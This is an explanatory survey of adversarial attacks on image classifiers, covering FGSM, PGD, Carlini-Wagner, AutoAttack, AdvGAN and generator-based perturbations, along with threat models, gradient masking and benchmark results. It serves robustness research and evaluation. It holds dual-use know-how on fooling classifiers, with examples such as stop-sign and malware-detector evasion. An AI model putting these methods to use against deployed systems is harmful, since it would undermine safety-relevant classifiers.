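# Gradient-based and generative adversarial attacks: threat models and evaluation metrics

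## Adversarial examples, generative models and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning classifier gets wrong although a person would label it correctly. The usual illustration is a photograph overlaid with a faint pattern of noise that people can't see but that changes the classifier's answer. Researchers have also fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers, and face-recognition systems with a printed pair of eyeglass frames. The problem is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes work from 2004 on inputs that evaded linear spam filters. In 2013 two groups, one including Christian Szegedy and the other Battista Biggio, independently found that gradients are an effective way to construct such inputs, including against neural networks.

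Gradient-based attacks start from an existing input and change it step by step. Generative attacks instead get the adversarial example from a learned model of what images look like. Images are the main case for both because most direct comparisons of the two attack types use images.

### Classifiers, losses and input gradients

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x and outputs one score per class. The image is represented as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 of these numbers. Most classifiers turn the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

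A loss L(f(x), y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights and moves the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL. This is a list as long as the image, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that one pixel value rises. For a small change η to the image,

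L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + η · ∇ₓL

where the dot means: multiply entry by entry and add up. No single entry has to be large. Suppose the entries have an average size of 0.001, and the attacker moves every value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss. The 150,528 tiny contributions then sum to about 1.5. If the approximation holds that far, a probability of 0.9 for the correct class drops to about 0.2, after a change of one hundredth of the brightness range.

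### Measuring the size of a change

To say that a change is small, one needs a norm, a rule that assigns a size to a list of numbers. Three are common. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L0 simply counts how many values changed (strictly speaking it is not a norm, but everyone calls it one). Take a grey image of four pixels and two possible changes to it:

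| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0, −0.04, 0) | 2 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| (0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03) | 4 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The first change is smaller under L0 and L2 but larger under L-infinity. The norms can differ much more on full-sized images. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, allows an L-infinity change of 16/255, or 16 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. An attack that changes every value of a 224-by-224 image by this amount makes an L2 change of about 24. Turning one black pixel white makes an L2 change of only 1.7 but an L-infinity change of 1, the largest possible.

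The limit, 16/255 in that benchmark, is called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon). It stands in for human judgement, on the assumption that a small enough change leaves the content of the image the same. How well this works depends on the task. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that L0 may suit inputs made of yes-or-no features, and that for malware the size of the change may hardly matter as long as the program still does its harm. The paper calls norm-bounded attacks a "highly limited" picture of real threats, but keeps this threat model because it is precise and because a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. Robustness within the budget does not imply robustness in general.

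### GANs, diffusion models and latent codes

A generative model is a neural network trained on a set of examples to produce new ones that look as if they came from the same source. Two kinds matter for attacks on image classifiers.

The generative adversarial network, or GAN, comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. It consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator D receives an image and outputs the probability that it is a real one from the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Training alternates between them, and both work on the same quantity,

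E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where E stands for an average, taken over real images x in the first term and over random z in the second. Updates to D push it up and updates to G push it down. In the ideal case the generator ends up reproducing the distribution of the training images exactly, and the discriminator can do no better than answer ½ every time. "Adversarial" in the name refers to this contest between two networks. It has nothing to do with adversarial examples, although the same word now turns up in both senses in the same papers.

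A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, fix a process that mixes an image with random noise over 1,000 steps until almost nothing of the image remains. At step t the result is

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · n

with x₀ the clean image, n the noise, and aₜ a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0. Nothing in this half needs learning. The network sees xₜ and t, predicts n, and training lowers the squared error of that prediction. To make a new image, one starts from pure noise and applies the network again and again, each time taking away a little of the noise it predicts. This is slow next to a GAN, which needs a single pass. It also leaves an attacker many intermediate points at which to interfere.

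The list z that a GAN's generator receives is a latent code, and the space of all such lists is the latent space. Nearby codes tend to give similar images. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line from one code to another, the generated digits changed from one numeral into the next. The generator is also differentiable, so an attacker who can compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the image can use the chain rule to find the gradient with respect to the code, and use that to decide how to change the code.

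The term "latent" is looser in diffusion models. In Ho and colleagues' model, the noisy images xₜ are latents as large as the original image. For speed, many later models first compress the image with a separate autoencoder, then add and remove noise in the smaller space, as *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) explains. A "latent" attack on such a model may therefore alter the starting noise or any of the partly denoised codes that follow.

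A generative model trained on many classes can produce an image of any of them. Conditioning on a class restricts sampling to images with a given label. A GAN can do this by taking the label as a second input, G(z, y). *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (2026) describes two ways to condition diffusion models. Classifier guidance adds the gradient of a separate classifier, trained on noisy images, to every denoising step. Classifier-free guidance trains a single network both with and without the label, and steers by combining its two predictions. Conditioning lets an attacker choose the label an image is supposed to have. For example, an attacker can generate images of stop signs and look for one that the classifier reads as something else. Whether people would agree that the image shows a stop sign must be checked separately.

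### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and may change. The classifier under attack is called the target model, or the "victim model" in many papers.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one particular wrong answer, the target class, which is usually much harder to achieve. Wang and colleagues give untargeted attacks 10 steps and targeted attacks 300. In some settings, only one kind of error matters to the attacker. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless, and gains nothing if a harmless program is flagged as malicious.

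Knowledge covers what the attacker has learned about the target model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a defender might reveal or hold back: the architecture, the weights, the training algorithm, the training data, and any randomness used at test time. Access is separate, because an attacker who knows none of this may still be able to submit images and see the model's outputs, which may be full scores or only the winning label. White-box attackers have the weights and gradients, while black-box attackers have at most the outputs.

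Threat models often define the permitted changes by a norm and a budget, but they can use other rules, such as allowing stickers on a physical sign or any image that people still recognise.

An attack result is meaningless without these four entries. If the last one is missing, for example, the attacker may do anything, including replacing the photograph of a cat with one of a dog or tampering with the classifier's weights, and will succeed every time. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim that a defence works is usually either impossible to refute or trivially false.

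The attacker's access to the model can change a result just as drastically. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, a basic iterative gradient attack succeeds 99.6% of the time against the network whose gradients it used. The same images fool a vision transformer, a network of a different design, 7.5% of the time, so quoting either figure alone would be badly misleading.

The choice of norm can determine whether an attack refutes a defence's robustness claim. Carlini and colleagues imagine a defence claimed to be robust to L2 changes of up to 1.5, and an attack that defeats it with L-infinity changes below 0.1. On a 28-by-28 grey image, changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L2 change of 2.8, so the attack may lie well outside the claim. They consider such a finding useful evidence of how much the claim is worth in practice, although it does not refute it.

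### Two definitions of an adversarial example

The permitted changes also determine which images count as adversarial examples. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) describe an attacker who wants a car to misread a stop sign. The attacker could put stickers on the existing sign or make a new one, perhaps smaller and in another font, that every driver would recognise but the classifier would not. A definition based on small changes covers only the first kind of attack.

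They therefore give two definitions. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, o(x) the label people give to x, f(x) the classifier's prediction, and T a set of test images. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are

Aₚ = { x in O : for some x′ in T, ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

In words: x lies within the budget of a test image that the classifier gets right, people give both images the same label, and the classifier gets x wrong. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

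Aᵤ = { x in O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

which is every realistic image on which people and the classifier disagree.

The first set lies inside the second. Take any x in Aₚ. It belongs to O, and the end of the chain of conditions gives o(x) ≠ f(x). Membership of Aᵤ asks for nothing more. The converse fails, since the newly manufactured stop sign may be far from every test image. An ordinary error on an untouched photograph also belongs to Aᵤ, because the second definition mentions neither an attacker nor an original image. (Papers that use budgets are not uniform on this point either: most, but not all, require that the classifier got the original right.)

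An attacker under the second definition thus has more examples to choose from, and a higher success rate may reflect the looser definition more than a better method. Song and colleagues fooled classifiers that had mathematical guarantees against small perturbations, but said that this did not break the guarantees.

This freedom makes the correct label harder to establish. In Aₚ, the nearby test image x′ has a label from the dataset, and for a small enough budget it is safe to assume that x keeps it. In Aᵤ, there may be no x′ to take a label from, so someone has to verify that the image still shows what the attacker says it shows. This condition is known as label preservation, and Song and colleagues paid crowd workers to check it.

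### Where the two families overlap

In the literature, the division between gradient-based and generative attacks does not exactly match the division between perturbation-based and unrestricted adversarial examples.

Many generative attacks use the classifier's gradient. Song and colleagues search a GAN's latent space by minimising a loss, and one term of that loss comes directly from the target model's output. White-box diffusion attacks do much the same at each denoising step. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, take the gradient away and estimate a direction from the target model's output scores instead, so a generative attack can also do without it. Nor does a generative attack have to be unrestricted. Wang and colleagues' benchmark includes "generation-based" attacks, in which a trained network outputs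 the adversarial image or the perturbation, under the same 16/255 budget as the rest. (Their label "gradient-based" is narrower than the usual one, and covers only methods that refine how the gradient is computed.)

Gradient-based and generative attacks differ in the space they search and in how they keep the result plausible. A gradient-based attack searches over pixel values and normally relies on staying close to a real image. A generative attack searches over latent codes or the weights of a generator. If it is unrestricted, it relies on the model having learned what real images look like. If it has a budget, it relies on both the model and closeness to a real image.

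Song and colleagues describe a limiting case in which a generative attack has almost the same objective as a standard pixel attack. A lookup table replaces the GAN, the "latent code" is the number of a test image, and the attacker can add a little noise to the image the table returns. The table can return only existing photographs, whereas a trained generator can produce new images, including ones that no one would recognise.

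## Searching the input with gradients

An attacker who has the target model's gradients can set up the search in two ways. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the change δ that raises the loss most:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A minimum-distance attack has no budget and looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to: the prediction for x + δ is not y

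In both fixed-budget and minimum-distance attacks, x + δ must be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. A fixed-budget attack either succeeds or fails on each image at a single ε. A minimum-distance attack finds a distance for each image, and these distances can be used to calculate the success rate at any ε.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest fixed-budget attack, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM:

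x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The sign function turns every positive entry of the gradient into +1 and every negative entry into −1, so each value in the image moves by exactly ε in the direction that raises the loss. The attack computes the gradient only once.

A linear classifier shows why this works. Suppose a classifier with three inputs computes the score

s(x) = x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 0.7

and answers "yes" when the score is positive. For the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) the score is 0.5 − 1 + 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the answer is "yes", and let that be correct. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. With ε = 0.1 the new input is (0.4, 0.6, 0.4). Its score is 0.4 − 1.2 + 1.2 − 0.7 = −0.3, and the answer flips.

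The general rule follows from looking at one term at a time. A change η alters the score by w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + …, and since each ηᵢ lies between −ε and ε, no term can lower the score by more than ε|wᵢ|. The sign step reaches this limit in every term at once:

s(x′) = s(x) − ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) = s(x) − ε‖w‖₁

‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm of the weights, the sum of their absolute values. In the example it is 6, so the drop is 0.6. No other change within the same L-infinity budget produces a larger drop.

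With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the drop is εmn, so it grows in proportion to the number of inputs while the change to each one stays at ε. Random noise of the same size does much less, because its contributions mostly cancel and their sum grows only with the square root of n. If all the weights have the same size, then on an image of 150,528 values the sign step moves the score about 388 times as far as typical random noise. (The argument does assume that m stays put as n grows. If the weights shrank in proportion to 1/n, extra inputs would not help the attacker.)

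Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear classifier that distinguishes threes from sevens in MNIST, a dataset of 28-by-28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. This budget is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the digits.

They also proposed that neural networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear functions. This claim is harder to defend. Many networks are piecewise linear, and if the proposal held strictly, an image and its FGSM version would lie on the same linear piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the FGSM direction crosses more pieces than a random direction does. This rules out strict linearity but doesn't show how inaccurate the linear approximation is, since a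 path can cross many pieces without the slope changing much.

### Many small steps

In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the basic iterative attack succeeded 99.6% of the time. It applies FGSM in ten smaller steps, computing a fresh gradient at each. A single FGSM step with the same budget fooled the same network only 49.2% of the time, so the slope at the starting image is evidently a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the budget.

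Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced this iterated form of FGSM:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. After each step, the projection Π brings the result back within the budget. For the L-infinity norm, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original and to the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues changed each value by 1 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale at each step, and took 20 steps for ε = 16.

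They compared the two methods on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy at ε = 2, after which accuracy hardly changed until ε = 32. It approached zero only at ε = 128, where the noise also makes the image unrecognisable to people. The iterated attack did better than FGSM at budgets below about 48, and its changes left the content intact.

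*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts the same procedure from a random point within the budget. This is called projected gradient descent (PGD), "descent" because it goes down the negative of the loss. ART, the software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), therefore treats iterated FGSM as PGD without the random start. For an L2 budget, PGD replaces the sign of the gradient with the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer.

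A random start lets the attacker repeat the search and keep the result with the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues tested how much repetition matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of a handful of images. The runs ended far apart but with almost equal losses and no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only the gradient of the loss would find much higher values than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They then trained networks on PGD's adversarial examples, a defence known as adversarial training. Against the researchers' strongest attacks, the networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes.

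Many attacks build on I-FGSM and PGD. Some add momentum, mainly so that their adversarial examples transfer better to other models. The evidence for the conjecture, however, is limited to networks trained normally or on PGD examples. If a network's gradients are misleading, 100,000 runs that follow them can give similar results and still miss adversarial examples that exist.

### Minimising the distance

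For a linear classifier, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary has an exact formula. The example above has a score of 0.3, so an attacker who moves all three inputs equally needs an L-infinity change of 0.3/6 = 0.05, half of what the sign step used. The smallest L2 change is 0.3 divided by the Euclidean length of the weights, √14, or about 0.08. DeepFool, an early minimum-distance attack, treats a neural network as linear, uses this formula to step towards the boundary, and repeats.

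Carlini and Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), is slower and more thorough. The requirement that the prediction be wrong gives gradient descent nothing to follow, because it is either met or not. They replace it with a penalty. For a target class t, the L2 version minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ), with g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

where Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before the conversion to probabilities. With κ = 0, g is the gap by which class t trails the leading class, and it stays at zero once t is in front. A larger κ keeps the pressure on until t leads by κ.

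The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed. When c is very small, the best solution is to leave the image unchanged, and when c is very large, distance hardly matters. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore use binary search to find the smallest c that works, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. In their comparison of variants, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. The smallest working c gave a distance within 5% of that from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

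Carlini and Wagner also had to keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. If the objective clips the values, one that has overshot 1 has a gradient of zero, so the gradient doesn't push it back into range. They therefore write each value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which stays in range for any real number w, and search over w.

The choice of penalty can greatly affect how often an attack succeeds. Carlini and Wagner compared the formula above (with κ = 0) to a version that uses probabilities instead of raw scores. When the attacker had to reach the hardest target class, the attack succeeded every time with raw scores but only 18% of the time with probabilities.

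### Where the search breaks down

An attack may fail because the budget contains no adversarial example, or only because the search missed one. The simplest way to miss one is to stop too early. *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (2017) reports a test of Carlini and Wagner's attack on networks whose weights can take only two values. Adversarial training seemed to help these networks considerably when the attack ran for 10 to 100 iterations, but by 1,000 iterations the benefit was within random error.

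An easy way to check for this problem is to add steps until the result stops changing. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) reports that neither going from 100 to 1,000 PGD steps nor adding random restarts lowered its defence's accuracy much. The paper takes the restart result as evidence that the gradients are sound. I don't think it shows this if "sound" means usable for finding adversarial examples, since every restart follows the same gradients.

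Saturated losses are a subtler problem. Working out the gradient of the cross-entropy loss gives

∇ₓL = Σᵢ≠ᵧ pᵢ (∇ₓZᵢ − ∇ₓZᵧ)

where pᵢ is the probability the network gives to the wrong class i. If the correct class leads every other by 120 in raw score, each pᵢ is about 10⁻⁵². Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, the sign of zero is zero, and the image never moves. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 can produce such gaps. It changes none of the predictions and leaves every adversarial example where it was, but FGSM and PGD stop working.

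Defensive distillation, an early defence, had a similar effect. It divides the scores by a constant during training and drops the division afterwards, which leaves much larger gaps between the scores. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses raw score differences, which don't saturate, and they found that distillation gave little protection.

Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, prove a counterpart for targeted attacks: the cross-entropy gradient vanishes once the network is nearly certain of the target class. By then the attack has succeeded, so the vanishing gradient only stops it from raising the confidence further. They also found that, with steps of equal total size, attacks using the plain gradient took 55 steps on average to reach the target class, while those using its sign took 116. This fits the linear example. The sign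 step makes the best use of an L-infinity budget, but Ozbulak and colleagues equalised the sum of the changes. By that measure, moving unimportant pixels as far as important ones is wasteful.

Some classifiers contain parts with no useful gradient. For example, rounding each pixel to a few brightness levels has a derivative of zero almost everywhere. The attacker can run the real rounding step when computing the prediction and treat it as leaving the pixels unchanged when computing the gradient. If the classifier behaves randomly, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* points out that a random classifier will eventually fail even on a clean image if the image is submitted often enough, so counting any failure in a long series of attempts overstates the attack's strength.

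Gradient masking is any defence that makes the gradient useless for the search without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using workarounds like the two above, and broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

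### AutoAttack

Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack in 2020. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if none of them makes the model misclassify it. AutoAttack has become a standard evaluation, partly because the four attacks fail for different reasons.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls, so the user doesn't have to choose a step size. One version uses cross-entropy as its loss. The other tries several target classes in turn and uses a ratio of score differences. Multiplying all scores by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, which removes the saturation problem.

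*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) describes the third attack, FAB, which is a minimum-distance attack. Like DeepFool, it repeatedly approximates the boundary as linear, but it also pulls the search back towards the original image. Each restart begins at half the distance between the original image and the best adversarial example so far. The last attack, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It changes randomly chosen squares of the image and keeps a change if it moves the output scores towards misclassification.

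### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, from June 2026, shows that masking still occurs and how an ensemble exposes it. Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by trial and error. The network picks a label, partly at random, and receives a reward of 1 if the label is right and 0 otherwise. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under a 250-step PGD attack with an L2 budget of 7.0, while the same network with ordinary training kept 5.00%.

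Zou and colleagues traced the difference to the gradients. In the ordinary network, successive PGD gradients pointed in roughly the same direction. In the other network, they were much smaller and often pointed in opposing directions, so the steps partly canceled out.

The paper's L-infinity results show how much its L2 attack missed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 16/255 gives an L2 change of about 3.48. Every image within an L-infinity budget of 16/255 is therefore also within an L2 budget of 3.5. L-infinity PGD at 16/255 cut the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 4.18%, while L2 PGD at 3.5 left it at 65.52%. Assuming both tests used the same trained network, its true robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 3.5 is at most 4.18%.

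The robustness also disappears under attacks that don't use the network's gradients. Zou and colleagues report 11.96% accuracy under Square Attack, compared with 11.6% for ordinary training. (AutoAttack's software normally reports cumulative accuracy, counting only images that every attack so far has failed to fool, and the pattern of the results suggests that these figures are cumulative too.) Transferred images give cleaner evidence. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network reduce the reinforcement-trained network's accuracy to 8.29%, far below its accuracy under PGD with full access. Attacks that work better with less access are a classic sign of gradient masking, and Zou and colleagues themselves conclude that the adversarial examples still exist and are only harder to find.

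Reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training kept 32.41% in the Square Attack test, against 19.55% for adversarial training alone, and 30.88% on the transferred images, against 9.53%. So reinforcement learning does add some robustness, at least against these attacks. But Zou and colleagues did not design an attack specifically for these networks, and attacks of that kind broke most of the 2018 defences.

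### Comparing the attacks themselves

A search can also fail because of the code that runs it. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original authors, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Each attack got at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The limit applied to passes because some attacks use the network several times per iteration, which would have made a limit on iterations unfair. Fixed-budget attacks had to divide their passes among about ten runs at different values of ε to find the smallest that worked.

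For each image, Cinà and colleagues took the smallest successful change that any attack found. Together these make up an imaginary best attack. They then plotted accuracy against ε for every real attack and compared the areas under the curves:

optimality = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the accuracy on clean images, ε₀ is the budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero, and A and A* are the areas for the tested attack and the best one. If ρε₀ is 9, A* is 3 and A is 4.5, the optimality is 4.5/6, or 75%. An attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores zero.

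For L-infinity changes on CIFAR-10, the targeted version of APGD ranked first with a score of 97.6%, compared with 62.9% for FGSM. Nearly all the leading attacks normalise the gradient so that its size doesn't determine the size of the step, and none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size. No attack reached 100%, which supports using ensembles of attacks.

Different implementations of the same attack sometimes differed more than different attacks did:

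| APGD, by norm and dataset | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
|---|---|---|
| L1, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART) |
| L2, ImageNet | 95.9% (AdvLib) | 36.2% (original code) |
| L-infinity, ImageNet | 97% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original code) |

In the first row, ART's version makes five random starts by default and the original makes one, so ART's version reaches the 2,000-pass limit before it can try smaller budgets. That default is more a poor fit to the limit than a mistake. On ImageNet, the original code used cross-entropy and the AdvLib library used the ratio loss. This difference may not fully explain the gap in their ImageNet results, since the two versions scored about the same on CIFAR-10.

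Other problems were bugs. Three implementations crashed under certain conditions, one of them whenever an image had a particular label. Some attacks failed on many images even with no limit on the size of the change, which a working attack should never do.

Because of the pass limit, Cinà and colleagues had to fit the whole search for c in Carlini and Wagner's attack into 2,000 passes, a small fraction of the 200,000 steps in the original experiments. A low score in the ranking is therefore weak evidence of how the attack performs at full length. The reference point is the best result that gradient-based attacks found, and on a model with masked gradients, all of them may have missed a closer adversarial example.

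## Training a network to output adversarial examples

A gradient-based attack such as PGD starts over with every image and may take hundreds of steps on each. An attacker can instead train a generator network on many images until its outputs fool a classifier. This training uses the classifier's gradients, but afterward the generator produces each adversarial example in one forward pass, without gradients.

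### AdvGAN

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced AdvGAN in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*. An ordinary GAN's generator receives random numbers. AdvGAN's generator receives an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x) of the same size, so the adversarial example is x + G(x). For a target class t, the loss is

L = L_fool + α · L_GAN + β · L_size

- L_fool = E[ ℓ(f(x + G(x)), t) ] is low when the target model f assigns the perturbed image to class t.
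- L_GAN = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(x + G(x)))] is the usual GAN contest, in which a discriminator D learns to distinguish perturbed images from real ones.
- L_size = E[ max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c) ] penalises perturbations whose L2 norm exceeds a chosen bound c.

Each training round runs a batch of images through G and passes the perturbed images to both f and D. Updates to G lower L, updates to D raise L_GAN, and f stays fixed. Xiao and colleagues used the gap in raw scores from Carlini and Wagner's attack as ℓ.

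The fooling term has a fixed weight of 1, so α and β set the balance. If α is too low, G can output any pattern of the permitted size, including obvious noise. If α is too high, G minimizes its loss by changing nothing, because D can't distinguish an untouched image from a real one, and the attack fails. If β is too low, the perturbations exceed c. With both weights near zero, G could draw an object of class t over the image, and people would also label the result t.

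A very high β turns c into a hard limit but doesn't shrink the perturbation to nothing, since the penalty and its gradient are both zero below c. A plain penalty on the norm would keep pulling every perturbation towards zero. Xiao and colleagues compared three losses on MNIST with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. The fooling term with a plain norm penalty succeeded 86.2% of the time, the fooling term with L_size 91.1%, and the full loss 98.3%. The improvement from the realism term is surprising, since it competes with the fooling term. The discriminator may have stabilised training, or the losses with fewer terms may have needed different weights, but one figure per version isn't enough to tell.

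AdvGAN was much less successful against adversarial training. It reduced MNIST accuracy to 88.93% on a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples. PGD reduced accuracy to 93.66% in the same comparison, but Mądry and colleagues' strongest attacks had already brought a network of this kind down to about 89%. In a black-box version of the test, AdvGAN left accuracy at 92.76%. *GE-AdvGAN* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) mistakenly cites that number as AdvGAN's attack success rate, which was about 7%.

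### Forcing outputs into the budget

L_size is a penalty on the average L2 norm, so it guarantees nothing about any one image, let alone any one pixel. Later designs enforce the budget exactly, with a projection. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, use a generator that outputs a whole image instead of a perturbation, and then compute

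x′ = clip( min( x + ε, max( G(x), x − ε ) ) )

The projection, which PGD also uses for an L-infinity budget, keeps each pixel within ε of its original value. Suppose a pixel in the photograph has the value 0.50 and ε is 0.06. If the generator outputs 0.90, the projection lowers it to 0.56. If the generator outputs 0.52, the projection leaves it unchanged. The raw output can therefore look nothing like the photograph while the projected image stays within the budget.

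The projection is applied during training as well as in the finished attack, so the generator learns to produce images that still work after projection. However, clipping gives a pixel beyond the limit a gradient of zero, so that pixel contributes nothing to training until it comes back into range. Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem with tanh, and PGD avoids it by projecting after each step and never differentiating through the projection. A generator can usually still learn because all pixels and images share its weights, and gradients from the pixels still in range keep updating them.

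### A relativistic loss

The network that Naseer and colleagues call a discriminator is an ordinary pretrained classifier with frozen weights, so it is not trained against the generator. It serves as a surrogate model, which the attacker holds and attacks in place of the target model. The loss has no realism term, so only the perturbation budget protects the image's content. Naseer and colleagues changed the loss so that the generator would work on unseen classifiers and unseen kinds of images.

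The generator is usually trained to maximise the cross-entropy of the surrogate model's scores for the adversarial example x′. A relativistic loss instead applies cross-entropy to the difference between the surrogate's scores for x′ and its scores for the clean image x.

For example, the surrogate's scores for a clean image x might be 8 for cat (the correct class), 2 for dog and 1 for truck. Early in training, x′ is almost the same as x, so its scores are similar. Cross-entropy's gradient with respect to the cat score is p − 1, where p is the probability of "cat". Here p is 0.997, so the gradient's size is only 0.003. This is the saturation problem that can stall PGD. Under the relativistic loss, the three differences between the adversarial and clean scores are about zero, so each class has a probability of about ⅓ and the gradient's size is about 0.67. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it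 would be about 0.999. Images that the surrogate classifies confidently therefore contribute to training from the start.

However, the relativistic loss measures how much the scores change, and a large change doesn't always cause an error. If the perturbed scores are 5, 4 and 1, the relativistic loss is about 5.1, compared with 0.3 for ordinary cross-entropy, but the classifier still predicts "cat".

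In Naseer and colleagues' test, the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes, by 7 to 9 percentage points on four unseen networks. They attribute this to a "contrastive" signal that doesn't depend on the kind of image. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, found a less consistent benefit over an older generator based on ordinary cross-entropy. With surrogates trained on ImageNet, the relativistic generator averaged 76.5% on unseen networks and the older one 73.5%. With a surrogate trained on chest X-rays, the relativistic generator scored lower, at 50.0% compared with 59.0%.

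### Separating features in the middle of the network

Nakka and Salzmann drop the surrogate's final scores from the loss altogether. Their attack, usually called LTP, trains the generator to maximise

‖ f_ℓ(x) − f_ℓ(x′) ‖²

where f_ℓ(x) is the list of activations at a layer ℓ in the middle of the surrogate. The projection is the same as before. The loss needs no labels and never asks for a wrong answer. It relies on the later layers to turn disturbed features into one. It also offers no way to choose which wrong answer comes out.

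Nakka and Salzmann favour the middle layers because of what each part of a network detects. Early layers respond to edges and colours, and disturbing them took larger perturbations. The last layers respond to whole objects and differ across networks and tasks. Middle layers respond to textures, which different networks represent in similar ways. They measured this similarity with centered kernel alignment, a score that reaches 1 for equivalent representations, and typically found values above 0.75.

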